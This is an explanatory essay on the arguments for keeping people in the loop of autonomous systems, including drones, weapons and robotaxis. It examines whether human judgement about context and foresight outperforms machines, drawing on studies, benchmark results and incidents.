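# Human judgement in autonomous systems: the arguments for keeping people in the loop

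## Human roles in autonomous systems and the reasons given for keeping them

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, including choices a person would normally make, without human input at the time. Examples include self-driving cars, many drones, some weapons, and the software agents that write and run code for their users. Usually someone still watches the system, approves certain steps, or can stop it. The common justification is that people have a kind of judgement that machines lack. Even if they do, a person stationed beside a machine may not get to use it.

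### A search with several drones

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes a search for someone missing in a river using DroneResponse, a system for emergency crews that uses several unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones). The drones search largely by themselves and may then help the responders deliver a flotation device. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes how a person supervising drones on a mission like this keeps track of each one's location, activity and condition, partly by watching it fly and partly through a screen.

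How much that person decides varies a great deal, and engineers describe this by the person's position relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person decides or approves. A pair of sea-rescue drones from the Indian Naval Academy needs a person's command for one step, according to Asianet Newsable's *Indian Naval Academy Team Develops New Autonomous Maritime SAR UAVs*. One drone scans the water with optical and thermal cameras, and an image-recognition model flags a possible person. A second drone then flies out with a lifebuoy, which it drops only when an operator gives the command.

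With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The DroneResponse supervisor is mostly in this position. With a human out of the loop, the machine gets its instructions at the start and nobody intervenes afterwards. Engineers at Novosibirsk State University have built search drones that can work this way. CNews' *В России научились управлять роем БПЛА без подключения к интернету* (2026) reports that the operator gives each drone a route and a task and presses start, after which the drones need no link to anyone on the ground. An onboard neural network examines the pictures, and a drone that finds a person can signal the others to stop searching and fly home.

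The best of these arrangements depends on the situation. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, think having a person approve every action suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision makes more sense where a person could not keep up with approving each action, and leaving the person out may be appropriate where regular communication is impossible. Cost also matters. A NASA-sponsored working group is trying to find the smallest number of operators who can safely oversee a growing number of aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026).

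The labels fit single decisions better than whole machines. The Indian drone, for example, drops its lifebuoy on command but then flies home by itself. Lawyers also define the labels differently from engineers. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone who can change, approve or carry out an individual decision as "in" the loop, including many people an engineer would describe as "on" the loop.

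An override is a person's decision to replace or stop what the machine proposes or does. In *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026), the operator can do this with a hand gesture for "halt", which avoids having to look down at a touchscreen at a bad moment. Human-machine teaming is a broader idea, in which people and machines depend on each other to do a task and can shift work between them. AVweb's *Autonomous Cessna 150, Helicopter Team Up in Rescue Test* describes a test near Ottawa in which one mission commander directed an autonomous plane and an autonomous helicopter. The plane searched for a simulated missing person, changed its flight plan as information came in from the helicopter, and kept watch overhead during the mock evacuation. Safety pilots stayed aboard both aircraft in case the machines failed.

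*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for action. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

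On this definition, a passer-by who spots a drone in trouble is not overseeing it, because nobody gave them the job. An assigned supervisor may still be unable to intervene if they lack the understanding to see that something is wrong or the control to change it. Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into several layers, from the person at the screen to developers and compliance officers.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, point out that the word "autonomous" conflates self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, with self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more capable than they were free, because failure would have cost so much that a sizeable team of engineers directed them in detail. A machine with plenty of freedom and too little competence is more worrying. Bradshaw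 and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, no autonomous system is autonomous, because every machine, even a thermostat, performs well only in the circumstances its designers had in mind.

### Where the loop comes from

The idea of the loop comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller works out a response and an actuator carries it out. The action changes what the sensor measures, and the cycle repeats. A drone holding its position against the wind goes through this loop many times a second. The same loop appears in machine learning under other names. Hobbs and Li match the engineer's "controller" to the "agent" of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

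*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the human version of the loop to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, perhaps one of the earliest of its kind. The diagram extends the circuit between sensor and actuator to pass through a person, who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. The person is literally in the loop, receiving information from the sensors and sending instructions back to the machine.

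In ordinary speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending them information, usually without expecting them to act on it. Wilson and colleagues think that discussions of AI confuse this meaning with the one from control engineering, and that people who may only be receiving information gain authority from the engineering term. They argue that most AI decision systems now in use have no loop for a person to be in, because data arrive from many places, a decision comes out, and nobody expects the decision to travel back to each source.

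"Humanwashing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means using the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure the public without saying who the person is, what they can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening changes anything.

The complaint about the missing return path is a little literal-minded. A clerk who can reverse a benefits decision has real power over it with or without a return path, and drone systems do have one. The complaint about missing information is much harder to dismiss. Crootof and colleagues deliberately define the human in the loop to include people who merely rubber-stamp decisions, because the law so often gives people a role in decisions without checking that they can do anything useful there. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that these set-ups involve many technical design choices and are prone to failures that the person often cannot control.

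Whether a person is in the loop can depend on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the lift, which has long run without an operator. Nobody is in the loop if the task is only to move the car to a requested floor, but every passenger is if the task includes choosing the floor.

### The argument from judgement

Behind the slogan there is an actual argument, though people seldom write it out in full. It goes roughly like this:

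1. Some of the decisions an autonomous system faces depend on context: facts about the particular situation that change what the right decision is, whether or not the designers equipped the system to take them in.
2. Some depend on foresight, because the choice that looks best now turns out badly once its later consequences count.
3. People supply both, partly through judgement that they cannot fully state.
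4. Nobody can program into a machine what nobody can state.
5. So machines will lack something that these decisions need, and people should keep a role in making them.

In the river search, context might be the supervisor's knowledge that volunteers are searching the bank on foot, so the figure a drone has just flagged is probably one of them. Foresight might mean holding two drones back for dusk. Sending them all to the likeliest stretch of water looks best at four o'clock but leaves every battery flat by dusk, and a system that ignores or underweights that later need makes a myopic decision. A veteran rescuer who says to check the bend below the weir but cannot explain why is using tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully state. Intuition is the quick judgement this knowledge produces, through recognition and without steps the person can report.

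*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a Communications of the ACM column on pairing people with machines, makes most of the argument for keeping people in the loop. It argues that machines cannot read the context in which people use them, and that experts often cannot say how they know that a rule applies to a particular case. It concludes that people should supply the judgement and machines the speed. Gerras and Hill (2025), both professors at the US Army War College, think that a belief in human intuition underlies American defence policy on keeping a human in the loop, and they consider that belief a dangerous mistake.

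The claims about context and foresight are empirical, and in this mild form few people would deny them. The dispute is over how often such decisions come up and how badly machines handle them, which the claims themselves leave open. The claim that people rely on judgement they cannot state is also empirical, but it is about psychology and is easily mistaken for a claim that such judgement is reliable. Gerras and Hill quote Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, who defined intuition as problem-solving that is fast and that the expert cannot explain in detail, a definition that does not require the answer to be right.

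The weakest step is the claim that people cannot program a task they cannot describe. For conventional software, this is almost self-evident. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) gives the classic statement of the claim, which is that before a computer can do a task, a programmer must fully understand the sequence of steps and then write a program that reproduces them. The paradox is named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

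Learned systems, however, get their skills from examples rather than stated rules. Developers supply a large number of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs fit them. A network can therefore learn to recognise a face without anyone writing down the rule for doing so. Autor saw this way round the paradox at the time, and described researchers building machines that infer from human examples the rules people apply without understanding them. According to an essay on "Polanyi's revenge" in Communications of the ACM, most of the advances from learning came in tacit tasks such as recognising images and voices, and researchers now neglect the knowledge people *can* state. A decade after his first paper, Autor (2024) wrote in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that AI can combine rules with acquired experience to support decisions.

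The step therefore fails as a general truth, but a defender can make a narrower claim. The column on context concedes that networks generate their own rules, but objects that these become fixed once training ends and that retraining is too slow to keep up with a changing situation. This worry is reasonable, but it is a different claim, about how well learned skills carry over to unfamiliar circumstances, which will vary from system to system and from year to year. Gerras and Hill reply that models can now handle some tasks with few or no examples. The column's own forecast that neural networks were unlikely to perform at the level of human experts fits poorly with its mention of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go.

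Even if machines lack something that people have, this justifies keeping a person in a role only if that person, with the time and information the role allows, would supply what is missing and remove more errors than they add. A machine also does not need to judge the way people do to decide as well as they do. Gerras and Hill say that those who assume otherwise confuse ways with ends.

### Ability and responsibility

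That argument depends only on ability, so it would no longer apply if machines became good enough. Other reasons for keeping people involved would remain. If a weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians better than any human can, someone could still object that nobody answers for the deaths it causes, or that being killed on a machine's decision is an affront to human dignity. Greater accuracy would not resolve either objection. An essay in War on the Rocks lists the usual grounds for human control of AI weapons as safety, precision, responsibility and dignity, and only the first two are matters of ability.

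Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that a person in the loop might play. Some, such as correcting the system's mistakes and taking over when it breaks down, require skill. But a person may also be there to give reasons to the people the decision affects, to answer for the outcome, to slow the process down, or just to keep a job. A regulator might want some of these roles filled even if that makes decisions less accurate.

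The border is not perfectly sharp. In the strong form of the dignity argument, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In a weaker form, the person matters because of what they do, such as attending to the particulars of a case, and a better machine might do some of that. Responsibility also presupposes some ability in the person who bears it. Blaming an operator is fair if the operator had the power, information and time to decide otherwise. An operator who lacked these may become what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and so protecting the technology, its designers and its buyers.

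Policymakers rarely say which of these roles they have in mind. Crootof and colleagues regard that as a serious failing, since nobody can tell whether adding a person worked without knowing what the person was meant to do. The main subject here is the reasons based on ability. These depend on claims about what people and machines can do, which evidence can support or refute, and better machines could weaken them.

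## Sensitivity to context: what machines miss and what people notice

The claim about context is the easiest of the claims about ability to believe, because almost anyone can think of an example. The best known comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared formulas with clinicians at predicting what people will do. In his example, an equation uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion score to calculate a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor broke a leg this morning. Anyone who hears this will drop the estimate to almost nothing, while the equation still gives 90%.

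Meehl's book also quotes a much broader objection to formulas, from the psychologist Gordon Allport. Allport denied that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending, because he saw every person as a unique case. Meehl's broken-leg example depends only on the weaker claim that an equation that is right about most professors on most evenings can still be wrong about one professor on a given evening.

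The example shows how a machine could go wrong, but it would take experiments to find out whether real experts make good use of such unrecorded facts.

### How a relevant fact goes missing

Designers decide in advance what information a system will receive. An equation that uses three facts to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema cannot take account of a doctor's report that he has broken his leg, because the condition of his legs is not one of the three. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) gives a medical example. A diagnostic algorithm might take in dizziness and an electrolyte imbalance but have no field for whether the patient is fasting, which can change how both should be interpreted. A patient seeing a human doctor can mention the fast.

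Sometimes the inputs contain the relevant fact, but training has not prepared the system to interpret it. A search drone's camera may well pick up the bright vests of volunteers on the riverbank. But if the training pictures hardly ever showed volunteers, the network had no opportunity to learn that a vest probably means "not the missing person". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems will behave outside the conditions of their training. The warning concerns proposals to move autonomous targeting from air defence, where conditions are fairly constrained, into cities and ground combat.

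An image classifier's output can look normal even when the input is unlike anything in its training data. A typical classifier divides 100% among its categories, so a mannequin floating in a river might be labelled "person, 94%". That figure compares "person" with other categories, such as "log" and "buoy". It does not measure how closely the picture resembles the training data, so a supervisor who reads it as ordinary confidence will be misled when the input is unfamiliar. Engineers have methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs, but these miss some cases.

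An enemy can hide the key fact on purpose. A 2024 UK government concept note on military decision-making argues that people can sometimes use what they know to form an idea of what is missing, and that this is harder for machines. It has people supply "context, goals, and constraints" while machines process the data.

Early AI researchers tried the obvious remedy of giving the machine more facts, and soon ran into what John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called the frame problem in 1969. A program that reasons about an action in formal logic needs statements about what the action changes and also about everything it leaves alone. For example, it needs to be told that flying the drone upstream does not move the weir, drain the river or change the missing person's name. Philosophers later used the term for the broader puzzle of how anything can ignore irrelevant facts without first checking whether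 each one is relevant.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this puzzle was fatal to the AI of the time. He reasoned that a rule cannot determine when it applies, so a machine made of rules needs further rules for applying them, and so on without end. People avoid the regress because their skills and familiarity with the world make some things stand out as relevant. This criticism of hand-written rules has held up well, but it is much less clear what it implies for systems without hand-written rules.

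### Judgement that nobody can codify

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend a philosophical version of the argument and also apply it to learned systems. They hold that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that machines cannot, and that these capacities are "uncodifiable". Their support for this is a remark in brackets that, if codifiable, the capacities "could – and likely would – be coded" into the system or into a second machine supervising it. Since nobody can do that, they argue, a person with good character, experience and trained intuition has to decide when and how to use the machine.

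This view draws on the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that no set of principles captures what a virtuous person knows. A kind person can see that one friend needs to hear the truth today and another needs to be left in peace, without consulting a list of kind acts. Any rule that covered both cases would have exceptions, and Wood and Rebera add that spotting an exception is not, or not only, a matter of applying another rule.

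One example is the "naked soldier", which comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer. A targeting system correctly identifies an enemy combatant whom its operators may lawfully attack, but he is having a bath or sitting in the sun. Many soldiers who had such a man in their sights did not want to shoot. One of Walzer's cases comes from the poet Robert Graves, who looked through a telescopic sight in the First World War, saw a German soldier bathing, and disliked the idea of killing a naked man.

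Wood and Rebera argue that a system built to identify targets will miss the detail that raises the question of whether the killing would be wrong. They do not claim that it would be. This case differs from the broken leg because the system may have all the data it needs. A camera can detect a naked man, but the system has no reason to treat nakedness as important. Designers could add a rule about bathing, but it would not cover the next case, such as a soldier holding up his trousers as he runs.

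Graves, however, handed the rifle to a sergeant, who took the shot. The two men had the same view of the bathing soldier but made opposite decisions, so it is hard to say which of them a machine would have to match. An evaluator who scores the system on whether it hits lawful targets will count shooting the soldier as a success.

The claim that good judgement cannot be codified is the weak point in the argument, because "codify" can mean two things. If it means writing down a rule, Wood and Rebera are probably right that nobody can codify good judgement, but this doesn't show that machines cannot have it, since learned systems do not need a written rule. If it means getting a computer to do something by any method at all, the conclusion about machines would follow, but in claiming that human judgement is uncodifiable, Wood and Rebera assume what they need to show.

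Another problem with the remark is its inference that nobody can build something because nobody has. Developers may have lacked the data, the money or a customer. The inference can also go out of date quickly, because missing abilities in this field sometimes appear within months.

Oddly, Wood and Rebera's Aristotelian account of virtue fits learned systems better than the old rule-based ones. On this account, people become virtuous through habit and practice on many cases, and develop a skill they cannot fully put into words. A neural network also learns from many cases, without producing a rule that anyone can read.

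McDowell has a good reply, which is that people extend a concept such as cruelty to new cases because they share the concern behind it. An outsider who had only studied past uses of the word might manage for a while, but would go wrong at the next unfamiliar case. If the same is true of networks, they should do well on cases like their training examples and badly on cases unlike them. But this is now a prediction about performance that people can test, so the argument no longer rules anything out in advance.

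Wood and Rebera also argue that, whether or not machines can pick out what matters, people are very good at it, or can become so with training, and that something important can stop a person who was not looking for it. They suggest that operators apply this sensitivity to the machine and get to know it as a handler knows a dog, learning the small signs that it is near the limit of its abilities. This is plausible if the machine shows such signs, but a classifier that labels the mannequin "person, 94%" shows none. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain these systems every few weeks or months, so an operator may have only just got to know one version when another replaces it.

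### People who had the context

People usually make the argument more bluntly in debates about weapons. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that "[a]lgorithms perceive patterns, not context". Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that "AI computes; it does not judge".

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to misidentify. On a wartime street, however, a crouching child could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window could be hanging out washing or taking aim. Soldiers work out which by reading behaviour and social cues, whereas software compares pixels with patterns from its training. Ramos doubts that more data or computing power will close this gap.

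The article opens with a mistake Ramos made in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Intercepted radio traffic suggested the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission, and the platoon fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet.

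This is a strange case to build the argument on. The people who made the error were highly trained, could see the ground, and had radio contact and air support, which is about as much context as anyone gets in close combat. Ramos also says that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That is consistent with Ramos's view that machines should inform the decision and people should make it, but the case gives no evidence that people will make it well.

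Much of this debate compares real machines with idealised people. Heller (2023), a law article on autonomous weapons, argues that critics of these weapons imagine a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, feels no anger or fear and reliably turns thought into action. Decades of psychology suggest that nobody is like this, least of all in combat. Heller also predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. That forecast may be wrong, but the objection to the idealised soldier would still hold.

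"AI computes; it does not judge" also describes how a machine decides rather than how well, which is the confusion of ways with ends that Gerras and Hill criticize. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) proposes assessing machines by how they perform under defined conditions, without claiming that they perform well everywhere. In two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries fired on coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. An official review found a chain of causes that included poor aircraft identification, weak situational awareness, the software, the displays, the operating rules and the operators' trust in the system.

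Those incidents took place in the sky, which Ramos considers orderly enough for machines. That is probably true of an empty sky, but when friendly aircraft are present, the system needs contextual information about whose they are. Dividing environments into easy and hard ones is therefore only a rough guide, because the difficulty depends on which facts matter to the decision and whether the machine has them.

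People can also lack the information they need. Hehir cites the bombing of a school in Minab during the 2026 war in Iran, but acknowledges that most of the blame has fallen on human error and describes it as a case of acting quickly on faulty intelligence. Out-of-date information about a building's use can lead to the same result whether software or an officer picks the target.

Still, people do sometimes show the sensitivity to context that supporters of human control expect of them. In *Keep the Human in the Loop*, Reed describes serving in a quiet sector near Kharkiv in 2022 and asking to drop a grenade from a drone on a Russian observation post. The target was lawful and visible, but the platoon commander refused because the Russians would take revenge and nothing about the position made killing necessary. Reed is not sure that a machine would have made the same decision. Reed also recounts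 allegations that members of another unit shot bound prisoners, and concludes that people are capable of both restraint and its collapse.

### A model of what context is worth

Stories like these cannot show how much context is worth on average, because each side chooses which stories to tell. The economists Iakovlev and Liang study the question with a mathematical model.

In the model, a person is a list of *n* yes-or-no facts, which statisticians call covariates. An evaluator wants to know some quantity *y*, such as how ill the person is, which is a function of these facts, *y* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Some facts are standard, like symptoms and laboratory results, and every evaluator has them. The others are nonstandard, like religious practices, finances or data from a fitness tracker. The machine receives a large share of the nonstandard facts, but the same ones for everybody. The human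 learns a smaller share, which can differ from person to person because they come out in conversation. Each evaluator estimates *y* by averaging it over all the possible people who match this person on the facts available to that evaluator.

Conversations are hard to model, so Iakovlev and Liang assume they go as well as possible. The human evaluator ends up with whichever permitted set of facts gives the person being evaluated the best result. The value of context is how much better that result is than the one the person would get from an evaluator with only the standard facts.

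For some functions, learning one more variable changes the estimate a lot. Suppose *y* equals *c* when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the same and −*c* when they differ, and the evaluator knows only *x*₁. The best estimate of *y* is 0. Learning *x*₂ changes it to *c* or −*c*. Learning that a patient has fasted is a bit like this, since it changes the meaning of something the doctor already knew.

But the person being evaluated does not know which function is the true one, so what counts when they choose an evaluator is the average over all the functions that might be. Here Iakovlev and Liang make two assumptions:

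- **Exchangeability.** The person has no idea in advance which nonstandard facts matter, or in which direction. Shuffling the labels on them would leave the person's beliefs unchanged.
- **Constant unpredictability.** A longer list of facts does not make *y* easier to predict overall. It only allows *f* to be more complicated.

Under these assumptions they prove that the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows.

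This happens because a longer list leaves more facts unknown after any choice, even though it also gives the human more facts to choose from. With twenty nonstandard facts, no standard ones, and a human who can learn up to two, there are 211 possible selections. Each leaves at least eighteen facts unknown, so the estimate is an average over at least 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible people. If *y* varies independently from one possible person to the next with standard deviation σ, an average over that many has a standard deviation of at most σ/512. The largest of *K* such averages typically exceeds the mean by no more than about √(2 ln *K*) of these standard deviations, which is about 3.3 for 211 selections. Even the best selection therefore typically moves the estimate by less than 1% of σ. A machine that receives eighteen of the twenty facts averages over only four possible people, and its estimate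 typically moves by about σ/2.

Adding more facts sharpens the contrast. The number of selections grows exponentially, but it enters the formula only through the square root of its logarithm, while the averages converge exponentially fast. Iakovlev and Liang also prove the same result for the person in the population who stands to gain most from context. This matters because defenders of human judgement usually have the rare case in mind, not the typical one.

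Which evaluator a person should prefer depends on what they want from the evaluation. An evaluator who knows nothing gives everyone the same average estimate, and one who knows more gives estimates that are further apart. A person benefits from this spread if their payoff is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis has this kind of payoff, and with enough facts the patient does better with the machine than with even the best possible conversation with the human.

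A concave payoff curves the other way, so estimates close to the average are better. In Iakovlev and Liang's example, a worker who dislikes risk and whose wage equals the evaluation should prefer the human evaluator, because the human knows less and will therefore stay closer to the average. The worker's preference is therefore little evidence that human judgement is good.

If the human learns 10% of the facts and the machine receives 90%, both results hold with 14 or more facts, given a fairly weak condition on how curved the payoff is.

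The model favours the human by assuming a perfect conversation, but it also favours the machine by assuming that both evaluators know the correct average for every combination of facts. A real machine would have to learn those averages from data. With eighteen inputs there are 262,144 combinations, and in the version with independent values no pattern links them, so the machine would need examples of every one. Iakovlev and Liang deliberately leave out this problem, along with human irrationality and bias on either side. They also leave out cases in which the human has information that the algorithm could never get, for instance because of privacy rules.

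### Why the broken leg escapes the theorem

Exchangeability rules out the broken-leg case. If it held, the professor would have no more reason to mention the leg than the colour of their socks. But everybody knows beforehand that a broken leg can keep someone from going out for the evening.

Iakovlev and Liang discuss this kind of exception. A patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. Telling the doctor can change the diagnosis a great deal, however many other facts there are about the patient. The theorem then applies only to the remaining facts, so a patient who has shared the facts with known effects should not expect much from discussing the rest.

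The result can also fail when only a few facts matter and the conversation can cover all of them. If ten facts determine how well someone will do a job, an interviewer with time to ask about ten can learn everything relevant. The number of facts that seem to matter for a task can also change. An algorithm may diagnose a disease from thousands of features in a scan that nobody can interpret. Researchers may then discover that a handful of describable features carry all the information, and two doctors could discuss those over the phone.

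The theorem is therefore a strong argument against searching for facts without knowing beforehand which ones matter. A large fixed list of inputs does that better. But the theorem doesn't count against a person who hears about the leg and immediately sees what it implies.

Designers could add a box for broken legs, and a hospital perhaps should add one for Chernobyl, but the equation would also need boxes for snowstorms, funerals, power cuts and babies who arrive early. Each of these is too rare to be worth adding, though together they may make quite a few predictions wrong. The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose version of the example Iakovlev and Liang quote, says that no formula can allow for the "infinite range" of such events. A person can apply general knowledge about how the world works to whatever comes up.

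Iakovlev and Liang point out that the standard facts can be treated as the inputs an algorithm already has. The value of context then measures how much the algorithm would gain if a manager identified further inputs and its developers retrained it. This gain is small on average when the manager is guessing, but it can be large when the manager knows why the missing input matters. A supervisor's understanding of the task is therefore more useful than the authority to add information.

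### Machines that take in facts nobody listed

Language models can also use general knowledge, and they aren't limited to a fixed list of inputs. If a user types that the professor has a broken leg, a model that has learned from a huge amount of writing about legs, cinemas and plaster casts can revise its estimate of whether the professor will go to the cinema. The case of the naked soldier has also been in print for decades, so a model trained on books and articles may well have come across it, though it might not act on that knowledge in a targeting system.

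Iakovlev and Liang distinguished between human and machine in 2024, but noted that language models blur this distinction. They still concluded that someone who wants accuracy should prefer a conventional algorithm with many inputs to a conversation with ChatGPT that reveals only a few facts. Their own exceptions limit this advice to cases where the person does not know in advance what the extra facts mean.

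Machines in general are no longer limited to a fixed list of inputs, although many deployed systems still are. The worry about rare situations is harder to answer. One benchmark comes close to testing the objection, raised in the Communications of the ACM column, that a network's rules are fixed once training ends.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles, and that people can solve all of them. The foundation's launch paper reports that the best AI models scored under 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

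That changed within months. The July scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores come from ARC Prize. The November scores are ARC Prize's verified scores, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
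| March | Best models at launch | under 1% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setups differ mostly in memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup uses features of OpenAI's interface that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, correctly stresses that the perfect score came only with the adapted setup, but that setup contains no hints about the games. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that general settings open to every customer are fair as long as testers report them.

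GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a setup that discarded its reasoning after each action, and five times as much when it could keep that reasoning. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model could not make sense of an unfamiliar situation, when much of the trouble was that the setup kept discarding its reasoning. Before deciding that a machine lacks some human capacity, it is worth checking what its deployers allow it to remember.

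With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. The model learned the rules of new games as it played them, after its training had ended. The column's claim that a network can use only what it learned in training is therefore false as stated.

However, the games leave out the hardest part of the broken-leg case, which is noticing that the important fact is somewhere else, like the doctor's phone call or the volunteers' plan for searching the bank. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. The player doesn't know the rules, but the test supplies everything needed to work them out. An excellent ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore strong evidence that a model can adapt to unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence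 that it will realise, in the middle of a job, that something it was never told has changed what the job requires.

### A safer driver that enters a closed road

Driverless cars can miss context on the road. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), which reports these events, also includes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

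The two are compatible, as some arithmetic shows. An overall crash rate is an average weighted by how often each kind of situation comes up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 miles in every 1,000 are ordinary and one is strange. Human drivers have 1 injury crash per million ordinary miles and 5 per million strange ones, while the machine has 0.15 and 30.

The human average is about 1.00 per million miles and the machine's is about 0.18, which is 82% lower. But on the strange miles, the machine is six times as dangerous as a human driver. Because it never gets tired, drunk or distracted by a phone, the machine can do so much better on ordinary roads that a serious weakness elsewhere barely affects its average.

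The real figures may be very different. Waymo's cars might be safer than people in construction zones too, since human drivers also enter closed lanes by mistake, and the crash analysis doesn't measure how often they do. It counts injury crashes, so it leaves out any car that enters a closure without hurting anyone. It also ends in June, months before California's decision. The freeway incidents are evidence of a failure to understand a situation, but they are little help in estimating the rate of injuries.

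An average also doesn't show whether mistakes are isolated or shared. A person who misreads a set of cones makes one mistake, but cars that run the same software can misread the same cones in the same way, as several of Waymo's did. Small Wars Journal makes the general point that machines can fail at scale. A city could reasonably accept a few scattered human mistakes but object to a fault that an entire fleet shares, even if the expected number of injuries were the same.

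The average is the better guide to whether these cars should be on the road at all, and Waymo's is very good. But it is a poor guide to where a person could still help. A closed freeway is a broken-leg case, since almost any driver knows what it means when patrol cars are holding back the traffic. Because people can identify this kind of situation in advance, Waymo has options besides putting a driver back in every car. It can teach the software about closures, keep the cars off freeways until it has done so, or let remote staff help a car that gets stuck. These options all depend on someone having thought of the situation or on the car detecting that it is in trouble. A person who is watching is most useful when neither is true, provided that they notice the problem.

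## Short-sighted decisions and human foresight

A machine can have every relevant fact and still choose badly because it gives too little weight to what happens later. This is a different fault from missing context. In the river search, a system that sends out every drone at four o'clock may have accurate data on battery life, but it gives no weight to whether any drones will still be able to fly at dusk.

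Short-sightedness in autonomous systems has at least three causes, though it is often treated as a single weakness in the argument for human foresight. Fixing one cause can make another worse. The objective may discount later effects or leave them out, the search for a good option may stop too early, or the system may pursue something measurable that drifts away from the real goal over time.

### What makes a choice short-sighted

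Reinforcement learning usually scores a course of action by its discounted return. If *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later and so on, the return is

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designers choose. At 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

Suppose option A gives a reward of 10 now and nothing afterwards, while option B gives 2 now and 5 in each of the next three steps. A's return is 10 for any discount factor γ, but B's return is 2 + 5(γ + γ² + γ³), which depends heavily on γ.

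| Discount factor | Return of A | Return of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | A |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.4 | A |
| 0.72 | 10 | 10.1 | B, barely |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14.2 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 17 | B |

The machine knows the same payments in every row. Only the weight on the later ones changes, and the choice switches just below 0.72.

Discounting the future can be reasonable. Someone in cold water may not survive until dusk, so finding them at four o'clock is worth more than finding them at seven, and sending every drone at once may be right. A choice is short-sighted when it discounts the future more than the situation warrants.

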